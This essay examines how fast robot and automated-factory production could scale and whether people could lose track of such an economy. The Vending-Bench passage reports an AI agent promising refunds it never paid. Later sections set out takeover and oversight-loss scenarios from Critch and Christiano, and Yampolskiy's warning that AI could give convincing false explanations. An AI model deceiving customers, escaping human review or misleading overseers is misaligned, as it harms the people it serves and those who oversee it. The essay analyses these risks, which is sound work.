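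At full speed, the line would finish a robot every ten minutes, but each robot takes much longer to make. UBTECH tests every robot for more than four hours, so at least 24 would be under test at once. Making the planned 10,000 robots a year at that pace would take 1,667 hours, or about 208 eight-hour shifts, so the line needs to run only about one shift a day. If it never stopped, it could make more than 50,000 robots a year. Sales may be a tighter limit for now, since UBTECH sold only 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026.

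XPeng, a Chinese maker of electric cars, started a production line for its Iron humanoid four days before UBTECH's plant opened. Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026) reports the company's claim that machines do more than 80 percent of the line's core processes. Engadget's *XPENG's Iron humanoid robot walked out immediately after being assembled* notes that XPeng didn't disclose the line's output or how much it had tested the robot that walked off it. Even if the 80 percent figure is accurate, people may still have a lot of work to do. If they still did a fifth of all the tasks, the weak-link formula implies that adding machines without adding staff could raise output at most fivefold.

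Robots may already do a little of the work on that line. *China's Humanoid Robots Are Walking Off The Assembly Line On Their Own* (Richman, 2026) reports XPeng's claim that Iron robots help build more Iron robots. But XPeng plans to use the first robots mainly in its shops and business parks, to greet customers, guide visitors and carry small items.

On 16 November, XPeng was still promising mass production of its IRON robot by the end of the year, but nine days later it moved the date to 2027, according to Tesla Mag's *XPENG repousse la production de masse de son robot IRON à 2027* (2026). TechNode's *XPeng plans January production of IRON humanoid robot* (2026) gives January as the planned start of production and the second quarter for a launch outside the company. XPeng had not sold any robots by late November, according to BGR's *Xpeng's New Iron Humanoid Robot Isn't A Toy* (2026).

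### Humanoids in paid work

Most humanoids don't yet do ordinary jobs. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* cites an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that more than 60 percent of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, research and data collection. The best-documented factory job was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in 2025. Figure 02, a humanoid made by the Californian company Figure, picked up sheet-metal parts and positioned them for welding.

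Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the F.02 robot loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours during an 11-month deployment. BMW Group says the deployment lasted ten months but confirms that the robot supported the production of more than 30,000 cars, which works out to about three parts per car. The robot worked ten-hour shifts, so 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or 25 five-day weeks. The rest of the deployment was presumably spent on testing, setup and repairs.

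The robot handled about 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds. Centrum.cz's Czech report *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* notes that it did the same operation throughout, while the people around it switched between tasks and dealt with anything unusual. BMW also had to prepare the plant by adding safety barriers and partitions and improving the wireless network, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Figure's targets were for the robot to place more than 99 percent of parts correctly and need no human help during a shift, but these targets don't show how often it actually failed.

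BMW is slowly expanding its use of humanoid robots. It chose AEON, a wheeled humanoid from Hexagon, for its Leipzig plant and plans to use it to assemble batteries and make components. BMWBlog reports that the goal is to have two robots in full production by the end of 2026.

City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes 15 Kuavo humanoids, made by Leju Robotics, that load parts at ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings. The robots couldn't hold the parts steadily at first and needed about 15,000 practice grasps, but they now succeed more than 98 percent of the time. A humanoid takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, compared with about 15 seconds for a skilled worker and as little as 10 for a fixed robot arm. ZhaoFeng uses humanoids because a fixed arm is hard to adapt when the line switches to a different part.

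At those speeds, a robot running day and night would load about 2,300 parts a day, slightly more than a skilled worker could load in eight hours. But after a year the Kuavos had loaded only a little over 60,000 parts between them, which one skilled worker could do in about six weeks at full speed.

At a success rate of 98 percent, fifteen robots working at full speed would still fail nearly 30 times an hour. If each failure took a minute to fix, the fixes would take up nearly half of one person's time. City News Service doesn't expect humanoids to take over more technical jobs in car-making, such as welding, painting or assembling wiring, for at least eight years.

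### Unfamiliar tasks and places

A robot economy would need machines that could do new work without months of preparation. In September 2026, Figure published results for Helix 2.5, an AI model that controls its robots. Market Business News reports that the robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes they had never seen, completing the whole task in 56 percent of trials. A comparable model that had not been trained on Figure's dataset of human behaviour did so in only 9 percent. The difference suggests that more data of this kind could help a great deal, but Figure ran the trials itself, and the robots had practised the tasks elsewhere.

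General AI models may also help control robots. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's Astra, which wasn't designed to control robots, could teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a robot arm. Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, argues that by the time robots can reliably do single dexterous actions, AI will already be able to combine them into complex tasks. He expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself.

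Much of that forecast depends on the word "reliably". A humanoid contains more than 2,000 screws, according to Sözcü. A robot that fitted each one correctly 99.9 percent of the time would fit all 2,000 without a mistake only about once in seven attempts. It would therefore also have to notice and correct its mistakes, as people do.

The shortage of training data for robots might ease quickly once robots were common. City News Service reports that a basic general-purpose model needs tens of millions of hours of data from real machines, but only about 500,000 hours are available. Ten thousand robots working 20 hours a day would produce 20 million hours in 100 days. But much of that data might be repetitive, and companies would first need enough useful work for 10,000 robots.

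### Businesses run by AI

Someone also has to buy supplies, set prices and decide what to make. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the AI testing company Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Claude could search the web, message customers, set prices and order stock, but people from Andon Labs restocked the shelves.

The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to less than $800. Claude found suppliers for unusual requests, but it sold metal cubes at a loss and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15, Claude didn't take the offer. At one point it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

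Anthropic reported better results in December 2025, after switching to newer models and adding better tools for tracking customers and stock. The business had expanded to New York and London and rarely had a losing week. Requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times before answering customers helped a lot. A second AI agent acting as chief executive helped less, because it approved lenient treatment for customers about eight times as often as it refused. The main agent also came close to agreeing to a contract that fixed the price of onions in advance, but an employee pointed out that American law forbids this.

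The agent did worse with outsiders. When *The Wall Street Journal* tried a version in its newsroom that year, reporters persuaded it to give away most of its stock, including a PlayStation, and it ended more than $1,000 in debt. An AI that manages factories would also have to deal with people and other AI systems that try to exploit it.

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which an AI model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine business for a year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of about $8,000, partly by promising refunds it never paid. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. In April, Andon Labs gave an agent a real shop in San Francisco, and the agent hired people to staff it. Davidson and Hadshar expect a similar arrangement early on, with AI managing people who do the physical work.

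Running a shop is much simpler than running a steelworks, but large factories already leave many routine decisions to software, as UBTECH does in Liuzhou. People still handle the problems that software can't, such as a supplier going bankrupt or a machine failing in a new way. None of these trials tested whether AI could handle such problems for a whole factory.

### How automated the parts are

A robot that assembled humanoids perfectly would still need a supply of parts. The table shows roughly how companies usually make the main parts. Practices vary widely between firms, and large plants tend to be more automated than small ones.

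| Part | What machines mostly do | What people often still do |
|---|---|---|
| Motors | Wind the coils and assemble common designs | Assemble small batches and set up the line for new designs |
| Reducers, the gears that turn a motor's speed into force | Cut, grind and measure the teeth | Load parts, adjust the fit and assemble small batches |
| Magnets | Mill, press, heat and coat the material | Move batches between machines, inspect them and run the furnaces |
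| Batteries | Coat the electrodes, then assemble, fill and test the cells | Repair machines, track down defects and start new lines |
| Chips | Carry wafers between machines and carry out nearly every processing step | Maintain the machines, solve production problems and develop new processes |

Much of the work people still do in making motors, reducers and magnets is loading, carrying and fitting, which the humanoids at ZhaoFeng and Liuzhou are learning to do. Chip-making is more automated and needs little of that work, but Lee argues that it depends on thousands of experts whose knowledge nobody has written down. Chips may therefore be among the hardest parts to make without people.

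The materials for these parts come from mines and wells that also need people. Walsh writes in IMD's article that automation has cut the usual staff of an oil well from 20 to five. The same number of workers can now run four times as many wells, but the wells would still stop without them.

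## How fast robot production could grow from where it stands

Even if better AI solved these problems and robots could do most manual work, there would be very few robots at first. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, while billions of people do physical work.

In April 2026, Epoch AI published *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), which examines how fast robot production is growing now and how fast other industries grew when demand suddenly rose. It then estimates how long the factories would take to build and which parts would run out. The study assumes that human engineers, managers and workers run everything, and it leaves out robots that help to build robots. An economy run by superhuman AI might therefore increase production faster than the study estimates.

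### Present trends

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, manufacturers would make about 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this trend. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. In addition, most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity, so current sales are a poor guide to demand for robots that can do useful work. The trend for quadrupeds is more reliable, because customers buy them for inspection and security. But Denain and Rivière don't dismiss the humanoid trend entirely, because few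 companies have invested in highly automated production lines yet, and such investment could keep growth fast.

Growth has slowed only a little since. Epoch AI's figure for 2025 matches that in Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* puts shipments for the first half of 2026 at more than 22,000. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) reports that Counterpoint expected more than 50,000 for the whole year, which would mean doubling about every seven months. That forecast now looks slightly low. According to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), companies had shipped over 38,000 by the end of September, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter.

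Manufacturing and logistics together accounted for less than 18 percent of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026, or about 4,000 robots, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). Most of the growth in the third quarter came from places like theme parks and shops.

The counts also depend on what qualifies as a humanoid. For the same six months, WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives 19,100 shipments worldwide, while Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) gives over 40,000 from China alone. EconoTimes' *Musk Sees 100 Million Humanoid Robots by 2031* (2026) cites a count of 36,000 that includes small, wheeled and pre-programmed models. Only 6,000 of those were full-size humanoids controlled by AI, the kind most likely to replace a factory worker.

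### What happens when demand suddenly rises

Robots that could do most manual work would sell far faster than today's. To estimate how production would respond, Denain and Rivière collected cases where war suddenly raised demand. The table shows the factor by which output grew each year before and after demand rose.

| Case | Before | After | After divided by before |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
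| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | about 4.7 |
| Small camera-guided drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | about 1.7 |

They multiply today's growth by 1.4 to 2.2, their range for the most comparable cases. Quadruped production now grows about 2.3-fold a year. After a similar shock, it would grow roughly three- to fivefold a year, doubling every five to eight months. Production of robotic arms, drones and wheeled robots would double every 10 to 16 months.

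This method is most doubtful for robot arms. Their production grows about 9 percent a year, and multiplying that growth factor of 1.09 by even 1.4 gives growth of more than 50 percent a year. Fighter plane production sped up even more, but the American government could order car factories to make the planes. But demand for robots that could replace human workers might be larger than demand for anything in the table.

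The economist Alexander Field finds that American manufacturing productivity fell sharply during the Second World War, between 1941 and 1945, mainly because factories suddenly had to make different things. Output still rose because the country put in more labour, equipment and materials. Productivity also suffered because Japan had cut off almost all of America's natural rubber by April 1942. Building a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing took four years, even with huge government spending. A robot industry could face a similar shortage of any part that few companies make.

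### Building the factories

New factories usually take 10 to 12 months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Denain and Rivière think Chinese builders could finish in six to nine months if cost didn't matter. Tesla's Shanghai plant began trial production eight months after work started on the site. In the West, converting existing car plants would be quicker than building new ones, since it takes six to ten months. Ford converted a large plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

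Until the first new factories open, production can't grow much faster than it does now. Existing lines may be able to raise output somewhat, since Figure says it went from making one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days.

Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 10 square kilometres of factory floor, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take about 40,000 workers, and running them would take between 40,000 and 120,000. The floor area is uncertain because the estimate is based on RoboFab, a plant owned by the American company Agility Robotics, running at 60 percent of its target output. Agility aims to make 10,000 humanoids a year there but now makes at most 500. If the estimate used 500 a year instead, the floor area would be 12 times larger. The original estimate is still reasonable for a mature industry, since it comes to about one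 robot per square metre a year, and car factories make about one car per square metre a year.

### The parts that would run out

Most parts wouldn't hold production back. For example, the world makes seven billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would need less than 0.1 percent of them. But some other parts are much scarcer.

| Part | Humanoids a year that present world output could supply |
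|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain-wave reducers | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| High-resolution position sensors | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

The supply of reducers limits how many humanoids can be made. The world makes about three million planetary reducers and two million cycloidal reducers a year. Denain and Rivière assume that each humanoid needs six planetary and four cycloidal reducers, so this supply would be enough for 500,000 humanoids a year, or about 30 times the number made in 2025. The practical limit is lower because other industries need reducers too. It would also be lower for robots with very dexterous hands, which could need three times as many reducers, although warehouse work and light manufacturing don't require such hands.

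*How quickly could robots scale up?*, an article from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, shows how much these parts matter with a simpler calculation that compares robots with cars by weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing 1,500 kilograms each, and a robot weighs about 80 kilograms. If car factories could produce half that total weight in robots, they could make about 840 million robots a year. But those robots would need five billion planetary reducers, nearly 1,700 times what the world now makes.

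Reducers are easier to make than chips because they need precision of micrometres rather than nanometres, and no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think companies' existing plans would at least double reducer output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030. After a demand shock, output might rise 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

These numbers are inexact. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that any estimate of demand for parts is speculative because robot makers have no standard parts list and rarely publish supply data. But the American bank J.P. Morgan also names actuators, the joint assemblies that contain reducers, as one of four main bottlenecks, along with hands, the robot's "brain" and production capacity (Shah, *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 by 2030 as deployment ramps*).

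### How many robots by 2030

Going from 16,000 humanoids a year to 10 million takes 9.3 doublings. That is 4.6 years if production doubles every six months, or 7 years if it doubles every nine. Starting from 2025, production would reach 10 million a year in about 2030 or 2032. By then companies would have made between 7 and 11 million humanoids. If each did the work of four people, as Binder assumes, they would replace 30 to 40 million workers, a small fraction of the billions who do physical work.

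Denain and Rivière imagine that the demand shock comes at the end of 2027, when companies are making about 200,000 humanoids a year. Based on the wartime comparison alone, production would reach 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. Their final ranges are lower because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories.

| Annual production at the end of 2030 | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Hard to reach |
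|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | Over 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Market analysts expect far fewer humanoids. IDC (2026) forecasts shipments of just over 510,000 in 2030, and the firm behind WAM's figures expects about half a million. Growing from about 50,000 in 2026 to 500,000 in 2030 would mean doubling only about every 14 months. Denain and Rivière assume a sudden leap in what robots can do, so the analysts' forecasts don't necessarily contradict theirs.

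The analysts' forecasts are not very consistent with each other. Morgan Stanley expects shipments of 446,000 a year in China by 2030, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026), and J.P. Morgan expects American companies to make 300,000 to 400,000. Those two forecasts add up to at least 45 percent more than IDC forecasts for the whole world. Analysts have also had to raise their forecasts. *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley increased its forecast for China in 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000.

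Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicts that there will be at least 100 million robots by 2031. Production would have to double every six months through the end of that year to reach about that number, and Denain and Rivière warn against relying on that trend.

### Shifting the whole economy towards machines

Before an automated economy could double every year, it would need more robots, as well as far more machinery, metals and construction than today's economy provides. Binder calculates how long that increase would take.

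He starts with a simple case. Investors put a share *s* of GDP each year into a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at a rate *g*. If a dollar of annual output needs *k* dollars of equipment, total output doubles after

*T* = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gk*/*s*)

years. Americans now spend about 13 percent of GDP on buildings and equipment. If all of that went into the automated sector, output would double in about five years. If only 0.1 percent did, it would still double in about twelve. Investing 130 times less costs only about seven extra doublings of a sector that doubles roughly every year.

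Binder then models the change with a 71-sector version of the American input-output tables, because the full set makes the calculation too slow. In the model, a planner decides at every moment how much each sector should produce and what new equipment to build. No sector can produce more than its equipment allows, and consumption can't fall below its present level.

Over a long enough period, the best plan is to move to the fastest-growing mix of industries, let it grow, and switch to the desired goods near the end, almost regardless of which goods the planner wants. Economists call this the turnpike theorem because a driver on a long journey saves time by getting on the motorway first, whatever the destination.

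Machinery and metals double within months because the economy makes so little of them now. Utilities, mainly electricity, are the slowest of the important sectors to grow because they are already large and power plants need a lot of equipment. Binder uses utilities as a rough measure of the whole economy, since everything needs energy. The table shows how many years they take to grow.

| Assumptions | To twice present output | To four times |
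|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plants run as they do now | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| With robot and computing costs | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| The same costs, with plants running around the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Around the clock, with half-year construction delays | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| The same delays, reinvesting at most half of output | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| The same delays, reinvesting at most 30 percent | 5.3 | 8.5 |

In the round-the-clock version without delays, the number of robots rises from almost none to about 20 million in four years and hundreds of millions in eight. That version is optimistic about the early years, because plants would need extra people to work at night until there were many robots to do it. But the model may also be pessimistic because it starts from today's economy, and companies may have shifted towards automation and machine-making before AI could do everything.

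Tearing down offices and shops for their materials would save a few months at most. People still use most of them, and much of the economy's surplus is housing, which is of little use for building factories.

#### Prices and consumption during the change

Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and builders, which would probably make physical goods more expensive at first. Higher prices would lead idle factories to reopen, and more people might work in factories during the boom than before it.

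In the basic model, people's consumption stays flat and all the extra output goes into growth, so the share reinvested passes 60 percent by the second year and approaches 90 percent by the fourth. Binder doesn't think a real economy would hold consumption down for that long. It wouldn't need to, because reinvesting more than about 70 percent barely speeds growth. Beyond that point, the limit is how fast the makers of machines and materials can expand.

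Even after the economy started doubling quickly, giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take time. Binder estimates that it would require more than ten times today's physical output.

### When robots would start to speed things up

Binder's robot numbers are similar to Denain and Rivière's, even though he assumes that AI can do all the work from the start and they assume that people still run the factories. If companies were making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year three years after the demand shock, and production doubled once more in the fourth year, there would then be roughly 10 to 20 million, compared with Binder's 20 million. Binder cites their study as a check on his own, but the agreement is only rough because he counts robots by cost, at $30,000 each, and his sectors are too broad to reveal a shortage of reducers.

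The two studies differ more on what would run short. Denain and Rivière expect factories and reducers to limit robot production, while Binder thinks robots would be easier to supply than energy and raw materials. Both could be right at different times, with robots scarce for the first few years and electricity mattering more once there were tens of millions of them.

Denain and Rivière think robots would start speeding up their own production after the first few waves. Their staffing figures suggest that building and running enough robot factories to make 10 million humanoids a year would take at most 160,000 people. If one humanoid could replace one person, an industry making 1.5 million a year could supply that many in under six weeks. So robots could take over this work by about 2030 in the study's scenario, even at the low end of its range.

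That might not save much time, because factories also have to wait for equipment, testing and parts. Robots would help more once there were enough to also build power plants, mines and parts factories around the clock. In Binder's model, that takes tens of millions of robots, a number reached about four years after full automation. AI could help sooner by managing human workers and redesigning robots to use fewer scarce parts, since neither requires more robots.

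We can only guess how much superhuman AI would speed up robot production. A commenter on *Once robots can do physical jobs*, a version of the 80,000 Hours article, guesses that companies could be making a billion humanoids a year about a year after AI far surpasses people. Starting from about 50,000 a year, production would have to double every three and a half weeks, but even the fastest factories take six months to build. AI would have to find a much faster way to build factories, or design robots that existing factories could make from parts that are already plentiful.

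## The case that people would lose track of such an economy

If robots and factories began to double every year, people could lose track of the economy, meaning that nobody could tell what its main systems do, why they do it or whether the results are good. This could happen if changes come too quickly for people to examine, if there are too many to examine, or if they rest on ideas that no person can grasp.

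Any one of these could happen without the others. If robots built coal plants of one familiar design and doubled their number every few months, engineers would understand every plant, but hundreds might be running before the legislature finished debating them. If AI made a trillion simple changes a year to an economy that was barely growing, inspectors could understand any change they looked at but would never see most of them. And if AI introduced one new kind of reactor every ten years, people would have plenty of time to study each one but might still not understand it.

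### Pace

Governments set their timetables to suit economies that take decades to double. The table shows how many times larger a self-replicating robot economy would be by the end of some common procedures.

| Procedure | Doubling every 23 years | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-day public notice | 1.001 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Annual budget | 1.03 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Law that takes three years to pass | 1.09 | 2.8 | 8 |
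| Four-year term of office | 1.13 | 4 | 16 |

If the economy doubled every year, a law that took three years to pass would apply to an economy eight times as large as the one its drafters had studied. Over a president's four-year term, the economy would grow sixteenfold. An economy growing at 3 percent a year grows about 20-fold in a century, and yearly doubling would produce the same growth in a little over four years.

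Technology could also advance faster. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the Forethought researchers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to do research would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Their main reason is that AI's total cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast as people's.

To show what this would be like, they compress the history of 1925 to 2025 into a decade. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

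MacAskill and Moorhouse expect technology to speed up much more than human thought. If both sped up equally, the same events would simply happen sooner. They compare the mismatch to a century of ordinary technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. The American Food and Drug Administration must announce its advisers' meetings at least 15 days ahead, which may be one reason it took almost a month after the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine results to hold a key meeting about them.

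A missile crisis isn't a very good model of a growing economy, however, because many rules keep working when there is more of the same thing. A limit on pollution per tonne of steel applies just as well when steel output is eight times as large. But total pollution could rise eightfold, so legislators would have to revisit some rules because of growth alone.

Institutions could also become faster, since much of the three years it takes to pass a law is spent waiting rather than thinking. If a legislature passed a law in six months, the economy would grow only 1.4-fold in that time. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that superhuman AI advisers could help significantly but expect human brains and institutional schedules to keep limiting good decisions. They don't claim that fast progress would be worse than slow progress overall.

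### Volume

Suppose a million inspectors each examine ten changes a day, every day of the year, spending 48 minutes on each change in an eight-hour day. Together they cover 3.65 billion changes a year. If the economy makes one billion notable changes in the first year, such as new part designs or new control software, the inspectors can examine all of them. But if the number doubles every year, they fall behind in the third year. Ten years after the first, there are 1,024 billion changes a year, and the inspectors cover 0.36 percent of them. Covering them all would take 280 million inspectors. The number of changes might grow more slowly than output, though, if many new factories shared one design.

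Changes can also affect each other. A new lubricant and a new bearing might each work well alone but fail together. A thousand changes make 499,500 possible pairs, and doubling the number of changes roughly quadruples the pairs. Most pairs would never interact, but somebody would have to work out which ones did.

In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), says he thinks people have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there are fewer of them and more human labour goes into each. As an automated economy grew, every doubling in the number of systems would halve the human attention available for each one. Christiano thinks the most likely dangerous scenarios are those where very few humans understand the most important domains.

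### Depth

Human engineers usually design machines that other engineers can understand. They divide a machine into parts with separate jobs and limit how the parts affect each other, because otherwise a team couldn't share the work or find a fault. A superhuman designer might keep track of thousands of interactions, so it wouldn't need these divisions. It might use one pipe to carry fluid, support a roof and damp the vibrations of a nearby machine if that saved material. Saving material speeds up replication, so designs like this could spread even if nobody wanted them to be hard to understand.

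People might come to understand some of AI's designs long after they are first used, as happened with steel. Smiths made steel for thousands of years before anyone knew what carbon did in it, but students can now learn the explanation. Other designs might have no explanation that any person could follow.

Some designs might also take people years to understand. If an engineer needed five years to learn how a plant worked, and AI replaced the design every two years, nobody would understand the plants in use. People would lose track because the designs were hard to understand and changed quickly, even though they could have understood each one with enough time.

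#### Whether some designs are impossible to explain

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that people could never fully understand some AI decisions. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it is both 100 percent accurate and comprehensible, and incomprehensible if no human could completely understand any 100 percent accurate explanation of it.

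His example is a neural network that approves or refuses loans using a hundred facts about each applicant. Listing all hundred facts and every number in the network would explain a decision accurately, but the list would be useless. Naming only the two most important facts would be clear, but it would be inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed.

Yampolskiy supports this with an argument about compression. A useful explanation must be shorter than the full model but keep everything relevant. No method can shorten every string of digits without losing information. For example, there are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one. Some decisions must therefore have no shorter explanation.

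The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't show that factory designs can't be shortened. Strings that resist compression look random, whereas working machines have a lot of repetition and regularity. Yampolskiy recognises that AI could stick to decisions it knew it could explain, but objects that these wouldn't always be the best. That may be true, but people might happily accept a slightly worse power plant that they could understand.

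He also argues that a human mind has a limited number of possible states, so it can never fully understand a mind with many more. But people can understand something without representing every detail. A bottle of air contains far more molecules than a brain has neurons, yet engineers can predict its pressure from its volume, temperature and the amount of air.

Yampolskiy also suggests that nobody could understand a concept requiring an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ ranks people against one another and doesn't measure how hard a concept is. People with computers and colleagues also understand things that none of them could have worked out alone. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats his proposal to measure an algorithm's complexity by the minimum intelligence needed to design or understand it. This measure would be more useful if someone could calculate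 it for a real machine.

In another argument, Yampolskiy treats decisions as mathematical conjectures and explanations as proofs. Kurt Gödel showed that some true statements about numbers have no proof within a given system of axioms, so Yampolskiy concludes that some decisions have no explanation. He admits that translating decisions into conjectures might not preserve their meaning. The argument also doesn't show a difference between people and AI, because a machine using the same axioms couldn't prove those statements either.

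Yampolskiy concludes that a non-trivial explanation can't be both accurate and understandable. This is too strong. In one of his own examples, a chess program explains why it sacrificed its queen by showing that the move forces checkmate in 12 moves, and a good player could follow that explanation. His arguments make it plausible that some designs have no explanation both short enough to read and accurate enough to rely on, but they don't show how common such designs would be.

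People can supervise a power plant without understanding it completely, but they need to know things like whether it might explode, what it emits and how to shut it down. A partial explanation could be enough, provided it was true. But Yampolskiy warns that AI could invent convincing explanations suited to the limits of particular people, and someone who couldn't follow the real explanation might have trouble spotting a false one.

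### Critch's production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch combines several of these problems in a story about automated companies. Technology firms sell AI software that can manage a business, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Largely automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities start trading with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that can operate without anything from outside companies. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers retire on generous terms.

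People gradually lose the means to tell what the companies are doing. Banks run by humans are too slow for the companies' deals, so the companies switch to purely digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a useful paper trail. Each company loosely aims to maximise production, but its real objectives are in a huge network of numbers that nobody can interpret. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. Legal cases are also hard to bring, because competition law is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting plenty of cheap goods.

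By the time people are certain that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, and humanity dies out.

Critch tells the story in several ways to show that the details don't matter much. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up, and regulators demand more detailed reports. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and the others either do the same or fall behind. Critch compares the process to friends walking to a restaurant, who will probably get there whoever leads, even if someone wanders off for a while. In his story, competition to produce more keeps the economy heading in the same direction.

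The most convincing step in the argument is that competition would remove people from decisions. If a human manager takes a day to approve something that a machine can do in a minute, a company that skips the approval can do much more. The claim that the paper trail would disappear is less convincing, because digital payments can leave very good records and governments could require companies to keep them. Auditors might instead have far more records than they can read, as some reviewers of AI's work already do.

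One critic asked why an AI managing a company for its owners wouldn't just explain the situation to the board. Critch replied that at first it would. But regular meetings would slow the company down, so the board would tell the AI to consult it less often. Every board would wish the others would stop doing this, but they wouldn't manage to agree. The AI would be following its instructions while making more and more decisions that the board didn't like.

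Critch also pointed out that small errors can add up. If each decision preserved 99.99 percent of what the owners wanted, only 37 percent would remain after 10,000 decisions. This assumes that every error compounds and nobody corrects them. Owners who could still recognise the problem after 1,000 decisions would have lost less than 10 percent by then.

The same critic doubted that competition would force companies to stop serving people, because serving them would cost so little. That is probably right in the long run, since consumption at today's level would be less than 0.1 percent of output after output had doubled ten times. Critch agreed that the long-run cost would be tiny, but he was more worried that companies ignoring human needs would get ahead early on, when the cost was still large.

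### Christiano's measured goals

Unlike the board members in Critch's story, who know they are confused, the people in Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) may not notice much wrong, because everything they measure looks good. Christiano gives the example of persuading Bob to vote for Alice. A campaigner can learn by trial and error which messages work, but not whether voting for Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants. Helping Bob decide that requires understanding what would make the outcome good.

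Machine learning can test huge numbers of strategies, so Christiano expects it to make measurable goals much easier to achieve than other goals. He contrasts reducing reported crime with preventing crime, and increasing people's wealth on paper with increasing their real control over resources. An investor in an automated economy might own billions of dollars' worth of factories on paper but be unable to get any of them to do what she wanted.

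People would try to manage by choosing targets that stood for what they cared about. For example, they might use a company's profit to measure the value it provides to its customers. Over time, the targets would stop matching what people wanted. Human discussion about the future would have less and less influence, because machines trained by trial and error would be much better at getting results.

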